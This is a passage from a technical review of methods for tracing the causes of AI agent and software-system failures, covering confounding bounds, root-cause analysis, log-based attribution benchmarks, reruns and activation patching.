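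Suppose the condition has no effect at all, and the agent fails with probability r without the confounder and br with it. If the confounder is present in a share s of the runs with the condition, it is present in s/a of the others. The ratio of the two failure rates, called the risk ratio, is then

(1 + (b − 1)s) / (1 + (b − 1)s/a).

This increases with s, so it is largest when s = 1, where it equals

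ab / (a + b − 1).

Ding and VanderWeele call this the bounding factor. They prove that the true risk ratio is at least the observed risk ratio divided by this factor, whatever the number or type of unmeasured confounders.

The E-value, which VanderWeele and Ding proposed in 2017, is the strength needed when a and b are equal. Writing E for both and RR for the observed risk ratio, we get E² / (2E − 1) = RR, and so

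E = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1)).

For the three-factor agent, the risk ratio for unsolvable tasks is 0.525 / 0.05 = 10.5, so the E-value is 10.5 + √(10.5 × 9.5), or about 20.5. A confounder just strong enough to explain the association would be present in every run with an unsolvable task and about 5% of the others, and would make failure 20.5 times as likely.

The two numbers don't have to be equal, but each must be at least 10.5, and the larger must be at least 20.5. Corrupted files are 10.5 times as common with unsolvable tasks, which is only about half the E-value. They can still explain the whole association because the agent always fails with a corrupted file and never fails without one, which makes b infinite.

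Extreme values of b are common in software, where a corrupted file or an expired password can make failure certain. A large E-value is therefore weaker grounds for dismissing confounding in software than in epidemiology. It helps to compare the E-value with specific conditions that could have gone unrecorded. *Using large language models for sensitivity analysis in causal inference* uses language models to suggest such conditions and to calculate and interpret E-values.

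A confounder much too weak to explain away the whole association can still change what one concludes about a single failure. Suppose a is 5 and b is 10. The bounding factor is 50/14, or about 3.57, so the true risk ratio is at least 10.5 / 3.57 = 2.94. The probability of necessity is then at least 1 − 1/2.94 = 0.66, instead of 0.905. If a and b are both 10, this minimum falls just below one half, and the investigator can no longer be sure that the task was more likely than not necessary for the failure.

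Sampling error lowers the threshold as well. Suppose the log has only 400 runs, with 42 failures on 80 unsolvable tasks and 16 failures on 320 solvable ones. The risk ratio is again 10.5, but its 95% interval is about 6.2 to 17.7. The E-value for the lower end of that interval is about 12.

The formula also requires a risk ratio. According to *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), this type of analysis works best for outcomes with two values, measured as risk ratios. Statistical software often reports an odds ratio instead, which compares failures per success rather than failures per run. *Methodological Tutorial Series for Epidemiological Studies* advises using the odds ratio in the formula directly when fewer than 15% of cases have the outcome, and taking its square root first when more do. The three-factor agent fails in 14.5% of runs, so under this rule its odds ratio of 21 would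 go directly into the formula and give an E-value of 41.5, about twice the correct one. It is better to calculate the risk ratio from the raw counts when they are available.

The E-value addresses only unmeasured confounding, and Ding and VanderWeele state that their analysis does not cover measurement error or selection bias. If reviewers are more likely to label a task unsolvable after seeing the agent fail, the log will show an association between that label and failure even without a confounder. Leaving some successful runs out of the log can have the same effect.

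*A Bayesian Reinterpretation of Cornfield-Type Sensitivity Analysis* (2026) points out that the E-value gives the strength a confounder would need to explain away an association, but not how likely such a confounder is. The paper's proposed Bayesian version addresses this gap, but it requires someone to choose a prior for something nobody recorded. If the log fits both explanations, with and without the confounder, it can't be used to correct that prior.

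VanderWeele and Mathur (2020), in *Developing best-practice guidelines for the reporting of E-values*, accept that people can misuse the measure. But they also cite a survey in which 52 of the 69 comparison papers, taken from the same journals, did not discuss unmeasured confounding. A rough threshold is probably better than not discussing the problem, provided nobody treats it as proof.

### Finding the root cause of a change

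Large online services consist of many connected programs, each of which reports measurements such as memory use and response time. A fault in one program can make many of these measurements abnormal. Root-cause analysis is the search for where the trouble started, usually by comparing data from normal and abnormal periods. In this field, a root cause is usually a variable whose own mechanism changed, rather than one that only reacted to changes elsewhere. Finding it explains why the system began to behave differently, but doesn't show whether a particular run would have succeeded without that change.

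In *PRIM*, Lohse, Dhir and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network on simulated systems with known root causes. Given normal and abnormal data from a new system, the network ranks the variables as possible root causes in about 7 milliseconds, without a causal graph. On PetShop, a test system with about 44 services and 48 deliberate faults, the root cause was among its top three choices 79% of the time, compared with 78% for a simple method based on correlation.

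The proof that PRIM's data identify the root causes assumes that there are no latent confounders, and Lohse and colleagues list latent confounding among the conditions that undermine it. PRIM averages over many possible causal graphs, but its training simulations contain no latent confounders either, so a confident score does not account for the possibility that one exists.

A latent confounder can mislead root-cause analysis. For example, an agent uses a search tool, and traffic on its servers is heavy half of the time but never logged. The tool times out whenever traffic is heavy. The agent's answering component gives a wrong answer if the tool times out or traffic is heavy. After a faulty update, the tool instead times out on a random 80% of runs, regardless of traffic.

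The update changed only the search tool. Before the update, the agent never gave a wrong answer when the tool worked, and now it does so half the time. This is because all runs without a timeout used to take place in light traffic, whereas half of them now take place in heavy traffic. An analyst who checks whether wrong answers still depend on timeouts in the same way would wrongly conclude that the answering component had changed too.

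### Graphs that allow for latent variables

*PORCA* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2024), an early method for this problem, learns a graph with two kinds of connection, one for direct effects and one for latent confounders. Starting from the measurement that raised the alarm, it follows the direct effects backwards at random and counts how often it reaches each variable. It combines this count with a measure of how unusual each variable's behaviour is, given its causes.

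Gong and colleagues tested PORCA on a simulation with 20 variables, a data-centre cooling system with 38 and a water-treatment plant with 51, hiding four variables at random each time. The table gives the share of true root causes found among each method's top five choices. RCD is an existing method that assumes no latent confounders, and they adapted it to allow for them.

| Method | Simulation | Cooling system | Water treatment |
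|---|---|---|---|
| RCD | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.54 |
| RCD, allowing for latent confounders | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| PORCA | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.67 |

The improvement from adapting RCD is good evidence that allowing for latent confounders helps, because the rest of the method stayed the same. PORCA's further advantage is less consistent. On the water-treatment data, it averaged 0.432 over the top one to top five choices, compared with 0.431 for the best competitor, which assumes no latent confounders. The theory behind PORCA also assumes that the effects of recorded and latent variables add together. In the search-tool example they don't, because a timeout makes no difference when traffic is already heavy.

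Caetano, Arone and Maciel (2026), in *Root Cause Analysis with Latent Confounders using Partial Ancestral Graphs*, describe their method, PAG-RCA, as the first to deal with latent variables from data alone, although PORCA came two years earlier. Their new contribution is to use causal bounds in the ranking. The method works as follows:

1. Combine the normal and abnormal data, and add a variable A that equals 0 in the normal period and 1 in the abnormal one.
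2. Learn a partial ancestral graph, which shows the causal directions that the data can settle and marks the others as undetermined.
3. For each variable X, list its possible parents Z, the variables that might affect it directly.
4. If the graph and data identify the distribution of X given Z in each period, score X by the average absolute difference between the two distributions.
5. Otherwise, calculate a lower and an upper bound for each period, and score X by the larger of the change in the lower bound and the change in the upper bound, averaged over the values of Z.
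6. Rank the variables by score.

The problem with step 5 is that the bounds and the true value can each change without the other changing. The table gives invented intervals for the probability that a variable is abnormal.

| Interval before | Interval after | Score | Possible true change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 to 0.8 | 0.2 to 0.8 | 0 | 0 to 0.6 |
| 0.1 to 0.6 | 0.4 to 0.9 | 0.3 | 0 to 0.8 |
| 0.45 to 0.55 | 0.05 to 0.95 | 0.4 | 0 to 0.5 |
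| 0.1 to 0.2 | 0.4 to 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 to 0.4 |

The probability in the first row could have risen from 0.2 to 0.8, yet the score is zero. The third row has the highest score in the table, even though its probability could have been 0.5 in both periods. The fourth row is the only one in which the probability must have changed. Caetano and colleagues argue that the score is above zero whenever the interval shifts, widens or narrows, but an investigator needs to know about the value inside the interval. A safer approach would be to report the range of possible changes and rank one variable above another only if its smallest possible change exceeds the other's largest.

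Even exact values can give the wrong ranking. In the search-tool example, suppose the normal and abnormal periods contain equal numbers of runs and the graph does not show whether timeouts cause wrong answers or the reverse. The formula in step 4 then gives the search tool 0.078 and the answering component 0.175, so the component that did not change ranks first. The method assumes that nothing in the system influences A, so setting A gives the same distributions as observing it, and step 4 compares the same conditional distributions that misled the analyst earlier.

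PAG-RCA's experimental results are mixed. In simulated power-grid failures, it ranked the line that failed first at the top in 48% of cases on a small grid and 43% on a larger one, compared with 46% and 21% for the best competitors. On memory leaks in Sock Shop, a miniature online store used for testing, it ranked the right cause first every time for one service, 60% of the time for two others, 20% for payments and never for user accounts. Caetano and colleagues write that the method placed the payment and user faults within the top three, but their results show a top-three accuracy of 20% for payments, compared with 80% for a simpler competitor.

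In the simulations with missing variables, accuracy rose as the researchers removed more variables, because fewer candidates remained to choose from. High accuracy in that test is therefore weak evidence that the method works well when information is missing.

### Searching for causal models that fit

*Beyond Conditional Independence* (Rahman, Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents RCA-DCM, a method that requires a causal graph that includes any latent confounders. To test each variable, the method assumes that the variable's mechanism did not change, lets all the other mechanisms change freely, and trains neural networks to imitate the system in both periods. If no such model can reproduce the data, the variable must be a root cause.

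In the search-tool example, the method identifies only the search tool as changed. Timeouts became more common and nothing else in the graph could explain the increase, so no model with an unchanged search tool can reproduce the data. The method does not identify the answering component, because that component did not in fact change and a model that keeps it unchanged can reproduce the data. The method assumes that the pattern of traffic is the same in both periods, so a change in traffic could lead it to identify a component that had not changed.

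Sometimes the data prove that a second component changed. Suppose 90% of runs had a timeout and a correct answer before an update, and 90% had a timeout and a wrong answer after it. If the answering component were unchanged, at least 90% of background conditions would have to lead to a correct answer when there is a timeout, and at least 90% to a wrong one, which is impossible. The constraint violated here is an instrumental inequality. Rahman and colleagues point out that listing and testing every such constraint is difficult, but a model that fits the data must satisfy them all.

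Testing one variable at a time also saves work. With ten variables there are 1,024 possible sets of root causes, but the method needs only ten searches. However, it can miss root causes. If the data fit both "only X changed" and "X and Y changed", the method can establish only that X changed. With limited data, no model fits perfectly, so in practice the method ranks variables by how badly the best model fits.

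In simulations with six recorded variables, four latent ones and three root causes, RCA-DCM ranked all three root causes at the top in 99% of cases. With stronger confounding, it did so in 84% of cases, compared with 65% for the best competing method. The researchers also tested the method on these harder cases with incorrect graphs. Adding 50% more false connections or deleting half of the latent confounders made no significant difference, but deleting half of all connections reduced the success rate to 76%. According to their theory, a graph with too few connections can make the method identify extra variables as root causes, and one with too many can make it miss real ones.

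A test on a physical device, a tunnel with lights and sensors, included cases where the true root cause was not recorded. When the root cause was recorded, the RCA-DCM method was right in 88% of 52 cases, behind two competing methods at 100% and 90%. When it was not recorded, RCA-DCM succeeded in about 85% of cases, compared with 73% for the best competitor.

A method can rank only recorded variables, so when the root cause is hidden, the method succeeds if it names the variables that the cause directly affects. In the three-factor example, the hidden fault directly affects only whether the agent fails. If the fault became more common, the best possible answer would be that something about the failures themselves had changed, which would not tell an engineer what to repair.

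On Sock Shop, RCA-DCM ranked the right service first in 88% of 125 cases, compared with 75% for a method that only measures how far each variable has moved from its normal range. The right service was among the top three in 99% and 97% of cases, respectively. On a second test store, RCA-DCM ranked the right service first in 78% of cases and the best competitor did so in 71%, a difference that was not statistically significant. An engineer who can inspect three candidates may therefore gain little from the more complicated method when the root cause is among the recorded variables. The researchers had no detailed graph for either store, so they used a rough one in which every service affects the one under test and all share an unrecorded common cause.

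Rahman and colleagues mention failures in groups of language-model agents as another possible use, but no such failures appear in their experiments or in those on PORCA, PAG-RCA and PRIM. PAG-RCA, PRIM and RCA-DCM compare observations from a normal period with those from an abnormal one, and the second test store supplied about 2,100 from each. PORCA does not need this division, but it learns from a long series of measurements. These methods could suit an operator whose agent began to fail more often after an update. Someone who has only the trace of one failed run has neither kind of data, and usually needs to find the decisive step within that trace.

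## How well can agent failures be traced from their logs?

Many AI systems have several agents, such as a planner, a web searcher and a programmer, which take turns and message each other. Attributing a failure from the log means reading the record of one failed run and identifying the decisive step and the responsible agent. The decisive step is the earliest step whose correction would have made the run succeed, and the responsible agent is the one that acted at that step.

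### Who&When

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced this task and a benchmark for it, Who&When. The benchmark contains 184 failed runs by 127 systems on questions that require web searches, files or calculations. A program assembled 126 of the systems, each for one question, and their traces have at most ten steps. The other system, Magentic-One, is a hand-built team of five agents, and its traces have 5 to 130 steps.

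Three experts each labelled a third of the traces and marked the 15% to 30% of labels they were unsure about. They discussed those cases until everyone agreed, then checked one another's work. This took 84 hours, or about 27 minutes per trace. The labels are careful judgements, but nobody tested them by correcting the labelled step and rerunning the system.

Later benchmarks measured how much experts agree about a trace before discussing it, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports agreement of 0.72 on which agent caused the failure and 0.64 on which step did. In *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), agreement on the step was 0.91 for customer-service runs, which averaged 29 steps, but 0.67 for programming runs, which averaged 120. Some of a method's apparent errors on long traces may therefore be errors in the labels.

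Zhang and colleagues tested three ways of asking a language model to do the attribution:

- All-at-once gives the model the whole trace and asks for the agent and the step.
- Step-by-step reveals one step at a time and stops when the model reports a mistake.
- Binary search asks which half of the trace contains the mistake, then repeats the question on that half until one step is left.

The table gives their accuracy with GPT-4o, averaged over short and long traces and over tests with and without the correct answer to the task.

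| Method | Correct agent | Correct step |
|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 20.6% | 11.6% |
| All-at-once | 53.5% | 8.7% |
| Step-by-step | 32.1% | 14.2% |
| Binary search | 40.5% | 13.6% |

The all-at-once method identifies the agent most accurately, at 53.5%, but it identifies the step less often than random guessing would. The highest accuracy for the step, 14.2%, comes from a different method.

The step-by-step method is prone to stopping too early on long traces. If the model wrongly reports a mistake at 5% of correct steps, it has only a 38% chance of reaching a mistake at step 20. Binary search can't find the mistake once it has chosen the wrong half of the trace. On traces with more than 90 steps, all three methods were almost always wrong.

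The methods did better at describing many failures together. On the Magentic-One traces, every method correctly identified the agent most often responsible. A team deciding which agent to improve first could therefore learn something from methods that are too unreliable to diagnose a single failure.

### What improved by 2026?

*DeFA* reports the highest scores on the full Who&When benchmark in the literature reviewed here, 72.3% for the agent and 52.7% for the step. The method maps which steps use information from earlier ones, flags suspicious steps, follows their effects through the map, and uses a model to choose among the candidates. Its developers also ran the 2025 methods on the same new models, which helps separate the effect of better models from that of better methods. The table gives their results with one of these models, GLM-5.2, where ErrorProbe was the strongest competing method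 at finding the exact step.

| Method | Correct agent | Exact step | Within one step | Within three steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-at-once | 62.5% | 17.9% | 46.7% | 68.5% |
| Step-by-step | 46.7% | 27.2% | 41.3% | 60.9% |
| Binary search | 54.9% | 31.5% | 44.6% | 60.9% |
| ErrorProbe | 59.8% | 43.5% | 51.6% | 65.2% |
| DeFA | 72.3% | 52.7% | 57.1% | 71.7% |

Both models and methods improved. With GPT-4o, binary search found 14% to 19% of the steps when short and long traces were pooled. With three models from 2026, binary search found 32% to 38% and DeFA found 49% to 53%. Better models therefore account for roughly half of the rise.

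DeFA loses most of its advantage over All-at-once if an engineer is willing to read a few steps on either side of the suggested one. With GLM-5.2, All-at-once comes within three steps of the labeled step almost as often as DeFA, and with DeepSeek-V4-Pro it does so more often (72.8% against 69.0%). DeFA is more useful when a program acts on the diagnosis. When its developers used its diagnoses to write lessons for later tasks, accuracy on those tasks was 6 to 15 percentage points higher than with lessons from the existing pipeline.

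The strongest commercial models do nearly as well with simple prompts. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Terra found the step responsible for the failure in 52.4% of short traces and 35.7% of long ones. Opus 4.8 had the best result on long traces, 39.3%. But these percentages are consistent with test sets of only 63 short and 28 long traces, which would give the 39.3% a 95% interval of about 24% to 58%.

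Other groups have trained models for this task. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) describes AgenTracer, an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 2,500 failed traces with labelled steps. Chen and colleagues tried to reproduce AgenTracer and three other published methods, none of which had runnable code, and could not match the reported accuracy. DeFA's figures also come from its own developers, so they need the same independent check.

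### High scores without a diagnosis

On a newer benchmark, Who&When Pro, DeFA found the exact step in 80.3% of 300 text traces. Most of the difference from its Who&When score comes from the benchmark, since all-at-once also scored between 68% and 72% on Who&When Pro. According to *ReCast*, Liu and colleagues built Who&When Pro by taking successful runs, injecting one error into each, and keeping those that then failed. This produced 12,326 failed traces whose labels come from the injected errors and so don't depend on an expert's opinion.

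But an injected error can look different from the steps around it. In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) trained a simple word-counting classifier that scores each step separately, so it cannot detect contradictions between steps. It still found the injected error in all 311 traces from a system that plays text-based games, and in 95% of traces from a second system. GPT-4.1, which was given whole traces, found 59% of the errors in the game-playing system.

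In that first system, the agent's written reasoning also stopped at the error in all but one trace. Models that Xu and Gao trained on these labels scored at least 99.7%, but they had mostly learned to find where the reasoning stopped. When Xu and Gao added ordinary reasoning to the steps after the error, the trained models' scores fell by 31 to 99 percentage points, while the untrained models' scores fell by at most 9.

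A third benchmark, AFTraj, mixes injected errors with natural ones. On it, GPT-4.1 and a word-counting classifier each found 50.3% of the errors. The classifier found more of the injected errors (66% against 48%) but far fewer of the natural ones (20% against 55%). Someone investigating a real failure should therefore give more weight to a method's results on natural errors, even though the labels for those errors are less certain.

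Scoring rules can also hide differences between methods. On a benchmark where several agents can be at fault, Xu and Gao found that blaming every agent scored 49.2% on a measure that gives partial credit, while GPT-4.1 scored 50.0%. When only the exact set of faulty agents counted, blaming every agent scored 1.5% and GPT-4.1 scored 20.7%.

### What do fuller records add?

Who&When records what each agent wrote but not what it was given to read. Suppose a programmer agent uses last year's price. The searcher agent is at fault if it sent only that price, but the programmer is at fault if the searcher also sent the current one. A log of outputs may not show which happened, because the system may have shortened or left out messages before passing them on. Chen and colleagues estimate that in at least 21% of the Who&When cases, a developer could not reliably attribute the failure from the outputs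 alone.

They therefore built TraceElephant, a benchmark of 220 failures from three systems, one of which is a single agent that edits code. It records the agent's full input as well as its output at each step, and adds metadata for each run (the agents' prompts, their tools and the system's design). The researchers then removed parts of the record and measured how accuracy changed. The table gives the results for a method in which an agent uses search tools to browse the trace.

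| Record available | Correct agent | Correct step |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 66% | 30% |
| No metadata | 57% | 23% |
| No inputs | 56% | 19% |
| Outputs only | 54% | 17% |

Using the full record instead of outputs alone raised accuracy by 12 percentage points for finding the responsible agent and 13 points for finding the responsible step, which are relative gains of 22% and 76%. Inputs helped more than metadata did, especially for finding the step. The comparison is good evidence that recording inputs helps, because the traces, model and method stayed the same. It also suggests an easy improvement, since anyone who runs an agent can save the messages sent to the model.

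Even with the full record, the method identified the wrong step in 70% of cases. In Magentic-One's traces, it found 52% of the decisive steps that occurred in the last third of a run but only 8% of those in the first third. Chen and colleagues suggest that a bad plan may have no visible effect until much later, while a late mistake often comes with an error message or a clear contradiction.

### Is the answer already inside the model?

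A language model might fail at attribution because it never computes which step went wrong, or because it computes this but doesn't use it in its answer. Zheng and colleagues tried to distinguish these explanations using seven small open models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. They saved each model's hidden states at the end of every step in a trace, then trained a probe, a simple classifier, on those states to score how likely each step was to be the one labelled as the error.

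The researchers also tested an intervention called grafting. A transformer has many attention heads, components that move information between positions in the text. On training traces, they found the heads that most often attended to the failing step and the heads that contributed most to the step number the model wrote. On a new trace, they take a vote among the first group to pick a step, then add a signal for that step to the second group. Grafting requires labelled traces to choose the heads, but no label for the new trace.

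The table gives the range across the seven models, using each model's best result from three prompting methods.

| Method | Correct step, short traces | Correct step, long traces |
|---|---|---|
| Best prompt | 11–24% | 4–18% |
| Probe | 37–48% | 18–29% |
| Grafting | 22–38% | 11–29% |

Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models encode the answer but often fail to express it. Grafting supports this better than the probe does, because it changes the answer through the model's own components. The probe's advantage may instead come from its training on labelled traces, which the prompts did not provide. It could have learned what mistakes in this benchmark usually look like or where they tend to occur. The study did not compare the probe with a classifier that uses only the words or the position of each step, and Xu and Gao's results suggest that this comparison is important.

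Xu and Gao also trained their own probe on a model with 8 billion parameters. On AFTraj it found 78% of injected errors but only 31% of natural ones, far fewer than GPT-4.1 found by reading the trace. For practical use, the small models with grafting still perform worse than the large commercial models with simple prompts.

All of this concerns the model that reads the trace. The hidden states of the agent that failed are a separate source of evidence.

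### Disturbing the parts of a system

An investigator can disturb a system's input and observe which parts react, instead of reading a single trace. Chowdhury and D'Souza (2026) apply this idea in *SETA* to systems that combine several neural networks. They tested it on image classification, text recognition and a vision system for railway maintenance vehicles, but not on language-model agents.

SETA does not need to know the correct output of any component. It uses rules about how each output should behave when the input changes in a way that shouldn't matter. If fog appears in a photograph, for example, an object detector may miss some objects but should not find new ones. The method works as follows:

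1. Run the system on an image and record every component's output.
2. Alter the image, for example with fog, blur or noise, and run the system again.
3. Check whether each component's new output obeys its rules when compared with the old one.
4. Count the run as a system failure if any component breaks a rule.
5. For each component, calculate the share of system failures in which it broke a rule.
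6. Divide these shares by their total, so that the final scores add up to 1.

If a detector breaks a rule in 80 of 100 system failures and a classifier does so in 40, their shares are 0.8 and 0.4 and their final scores are 0.67 and 0.33.

The railway system has one object detector and five classifiers, which identify details such as the number on a speed sign. Only two of the classifiers ran during the tests. The detector had the highest score under all ten kinds of alteration reported, from 0.07 for one type of noise to 0.50 for changes in brightness. These scores can't be shares of the blame, because shares would add up to 1, and the scores of the detector and the two classifiers add up to about 0.10 for that type of noise and 1.05 for brightness.

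As a check, Chowdhury and D'Souza used SETA to estimate the accuracy of three image classifiers without the correct labels. The estimates were all within two percentage points of the true accuracy. The estimates ranked the wrong classifier last, but the bottom two differed in true accuracy by only 0.16 points.

Chowdhury and D'Souza describe SETA's scores as correlational. When fog causes the detector to mark the wrong part of an image, a later classifier may change its output too, and SETA counts both changes. A component that gives the same wrong answer on every version of an image never breaks a rule. Applying SETA to a language-model agent would also require runs with an unaltered input, to measure how often each component's output changes by chance.

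### What makes a step decisive?

Researchers disagree about what to look for in the log of a failed run. *DCFA* (2026) contrasts labeling the decisive step with the approaches of two other benchmarks, one that labels mistakes that set off a chain of others and one that labels every mistake. Benchmarks that label a decisive step mainly use one of two definitions. Zhang and colleagues call a step decisive if correcting it would rescue the run, and they choose the earliest such step. Chen and colleagues define the decisive step as the earliest one after which every possible continuation fails.

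In the following invented run, an investigator has estimated the chance of success by restarting the system many times from five points.

| The run continues after | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| Step 4, with everything on track | 80% |
| Step 5, where a searcher misreads a table | 30% |
| Step 12, where a programmer uses the wrong figure | 10% |
| Step 19, where a checker approves the result | 2% |
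| Step 20, where the system submits the answer | 0% |

If a rescue means making success likely, the first definition selects step 5. The second definition selects step 20, because the system could still have noticed the mistake by luck before then. When a system makes random choices at every step, it almost always has some chance of recovering, however small, so failure becomes inevitable only when it submits its answer or does something it cannot undo. Reruns can't prove that failure was inevitable, because even after 100 failures in a row, the true chance of success could be as high as 3%.

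Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, examined 596 failures by customer-service agents for an airline and a shop. In each, they looked for a point of no return, the first action after which the correct actions could no longer produce the right final database. Only 66 of the failures (11%) had one. In most of the others, the task was still achievable when the agent stopped, for example by handing the customer to a human.

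For those other failures, Naagarajan and Streif label the point where the agent gave up, which is near the end of the run by construction. A rule that always names the last step is therefore right 67% to 96% of the time on their data. On the failures with a confirmed point of no return, the same rule does little better than chance. They recommend reporting how much a method improves on the best rule that ignores the log's contents. The methods they tested did no better than such a rule on failures where the agent gave up, although several published methods still did clearly better on other data.

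Chen and colleagues also say that if a later agent has the job of catching a mistake, the decisive step is the one where that agent misses it. In the invented run, this rule selects step 19, which conflicts with their formal definition because a 2% chance of success remains. Their labels for Magentic-One and the code-editing agent fall mostly in the early steps, where some continuation could probably still have succeeded. The annotators seem to have looked for the point where failure became likely, which is a more useful but vaguer standard.

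The definition based on rescue also has a problem. Zhang and colleagues' version corrects one step and then every later action. Taken literally, this makes the earliest mistake decisive even if it was harmless, because any run succeeds when everything from its first mistake onward is right. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) corrects the step and lets the system continue on its own, which is closer to the but-for test. But whether the system then succeeds depends partly on chance, so a workable definition would need to specify how much a correction must raise the probability of success.

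### How many reruns does a test need?

To test a suspected step, an investigator can restart the system from that point with the step corrected. Suppose that the system would succeed in 40% of reruns if the correction made no difference, and in 70% if the step was decisive. A successful rerun is then 0.7 / 0.4 = 1.75 times as likely if the step was decisive, and a failed one is 0.3 / 0.6 = 0.5 times as likely. After s successes and f failures,

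odds after = odds before × 1.75^s × 0.5^f.

One successful rerun raises even odds that the step was decisive to 1.75 to 1, a probability of 64%. If the step was decisive, ten reruns typically produce seven successes and three failures, which together multiply the odds by 6.3. Starting from even odds, it takes about 16 reruns on average to reach 20 to 1. If the step is one of 40 equally likely candidates, the odds start at 1 to 39, and reaching 20 to 1 takes about 36 reruns.

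This calculation assumes that the investigator already knows the 40% figure. Estimating it requires a second set of reruns that keep the recorded mistake and vary only the later steps. These reruns cannot start earlier, because the system might then avoid the mistake by chance. To have an 80% chance of distinguishing 40% from 70% at the usual 5% significance level, the investigator needs about 42 reruns of each kind. Distinguishing 40% from 50% takes about 390 of each.

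The correction can also bias the test. If the investigator writes the right final answer into step 12, the system will probably succeed whatever caused the original failure. A fair correction contains only what a competent agent could have produced at that step. Applying a similar correction to a step that nobody suspects would show how much of the improvement comes from the extra help.

Published reruns are usually more limited. Chen and colleagues have a model propose up to three steps where the mistake may have occurred and describe what each should have produced. They restart the system at each of these steps, steer it away from the suspected mistake, and observe only the next three steps. This raised accuracy in identifying the mistaken step from 30.3% to 33.3%, or about seven more traces out of 220.

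The test stopped after three steps because many of the systems would fail the task even after a correction, and longer reruns add more unrelated variation. It can therefore show that a correction improved the agent's next few actions, but not that it would have made the run succeed.

### What if the original conditions can't be restored?

A rerun can change hidden conditions that mattered in the original run, as well as the model's random choices. In the three-factor example, a failure on a solvable task is always due to the hidden fault. The fault has a 5% chance of being active in each rerun, so 95% of reruns succeed even if the investigator changes nothing. A success after a correction could therefore multiply the odds in favour of that correction by at most 1 / 0.95, or about 1.05. An investigator who reran the task once with the correction would probably see it succeed and might credit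 the correction.

Chen and colleagues keep the randomness of the model's choices low to make reruns more alike. But an agent that normally runs with more randomness may behave differently at the low setting, so the success rates may not apply to the system that failed.

Tools also complicate replay because they can read or change things outside the model. Naagarajan and Streif could give every replay a fresh copy of the database, but someone investigating an agent that issued a refund, sent an email or read a news site often can't restore the original conditions. If the refund has already gone through, the payment service will reject a second one, and the agent will have to respond to a rejection that did not occur in the original run.

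An investigator can replay the tool's recorded responses until the corrected agent makes a request that the original agent never made. A simulated version of the tool can answer new requests but may not reproduce the outage or strange response that contributed to the failure. With either substitute, the investigator should first run the agent with the original mistake and check that the system still fails about as often as it did with the real tool. If it does not, the substitute has probably removed part of the cause.

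## Does access to a model's internals settle the cause?

An investigator who has a model's weights can avoid some of the problems of rerunning an agent. A local model can replay a run exactly, so the investigator can return to the moment when the model wrote a wrong answer and change one part of its internal activity while keeping everything before that point the same. This is closer to a but-for test of the original run than a rerun with new random choices. It can show which parts of the model are able to change the answer, but it usually can't single out one explanation of the failure, because several incompatible explanations often pass the same tests. Outside investigators usually can't run this kind of test on a hosted model, since only the developer has the weights.

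### Replacing part of a run

A transformer processes text in layers. Each layer has attention heads and an MLP block, which processes the information at each position in the text. Every component reads from a shared running total and adds its output to it.

Activation patching replaces one component's activity with its activity from another run. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, describe the procedure as three passes through the model. Applied to a failure, it works as follows:

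1. Run the model on the input that led to the failure and save the activity of every component.
2. Run it on a similar input that does not lead to the failure and save that activity too.
3. Repeat the first run, but replace one component's activity with the version from the second run. Let the later components recompute, and measure how the output changes.

The third pass is then repeated for each component of interest.

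Suppose a model completes "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to" with "John" instead of "Mary", but gets a reworded sentence right. A score of how strongly the model favours the wrong name is +2 in the failed run and −2 in the successful one. If replacing one attention head lowers the score from +2 to +1, that head accounts for one point of the four-point difference, or 25%. The model would still answer "John" because the score is still positive.

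An investigator can also patch in the other direction, by putting activity from the failed run into the successful one. Patching into the failed run tests whether a component was necessary for the failure, while patching into the successful run tests whether it is sufficient. The two tests can disagree completely. The table shows the results when two components both push towards the wrong answer.

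| How the components combine | Replace one in the failed run | Insert one into the successful run |
|---|---|---|
| Either alone is enough | Still fails | Now fails |
| Both are needed | Now succeeds | Still succeeds |

In the first row, each component accounts for none of the failure by one test and all of it by the other. The three-factor example contains both arrangements, since an unsolvable task and a long budget cause the failure only together, while the hidden fault can cause it alone. An investigator who patches in only one direction could miss either kind of cause.

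Researchers use many such patches to find a circuit, a subset of the model's components and connections proposed as the mechanism behind one behaviour. One automated method repeatedly removes the connections whose removal changes the output least. Researchers then check whether the remaining circuit can reproduce the behaviour without the rest of the model. The result depends on how strict the check is. Many studies keep every outgoing connection of each chosen component, including those the search discarded. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that this can raise a circuit's measured accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the chosen connections.

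### Tracing a hallucination

Individual neurons are hard to interpret because most respond to several unrelated things. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) therefore trained a replacement for the MLP blocks of their company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku. The replacement has 30 million features, units that are each active on few inputs and often correspond to a recognisable concept. An attribution graph shows which features were active on a given prompt and how they influenced one another and the next word. The researchers removed the weaker connections, grouped related features by hand and tested the result by changing those features in the original model. Claude completed "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", but when the researchers replaced its Texas features with California features, it answered "Sacramento".

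The researchers used the method on an ordinary error. When asked to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Claude gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper he did not write. When asked the same about Josh Batson, one of the researchers on the project, it said it could not confidently name one.

The graphs suggest why the two answers differed. In conversations, a group of "can't answer" features is active by default and leads Claude to decline. Features associated with familiar people and known answers suppress that group. These suppressing features were inactive for Batson, but several were weakly active for Karpathy, apparently because his name was familiar. When Lindsey and colleagues strongly inhibited them in the Karpathy prompt, the "can't answer" features became more active and Claude eventually declined. When they activated the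 same suppressing features in the Batson prompt, Claude invented an answer.

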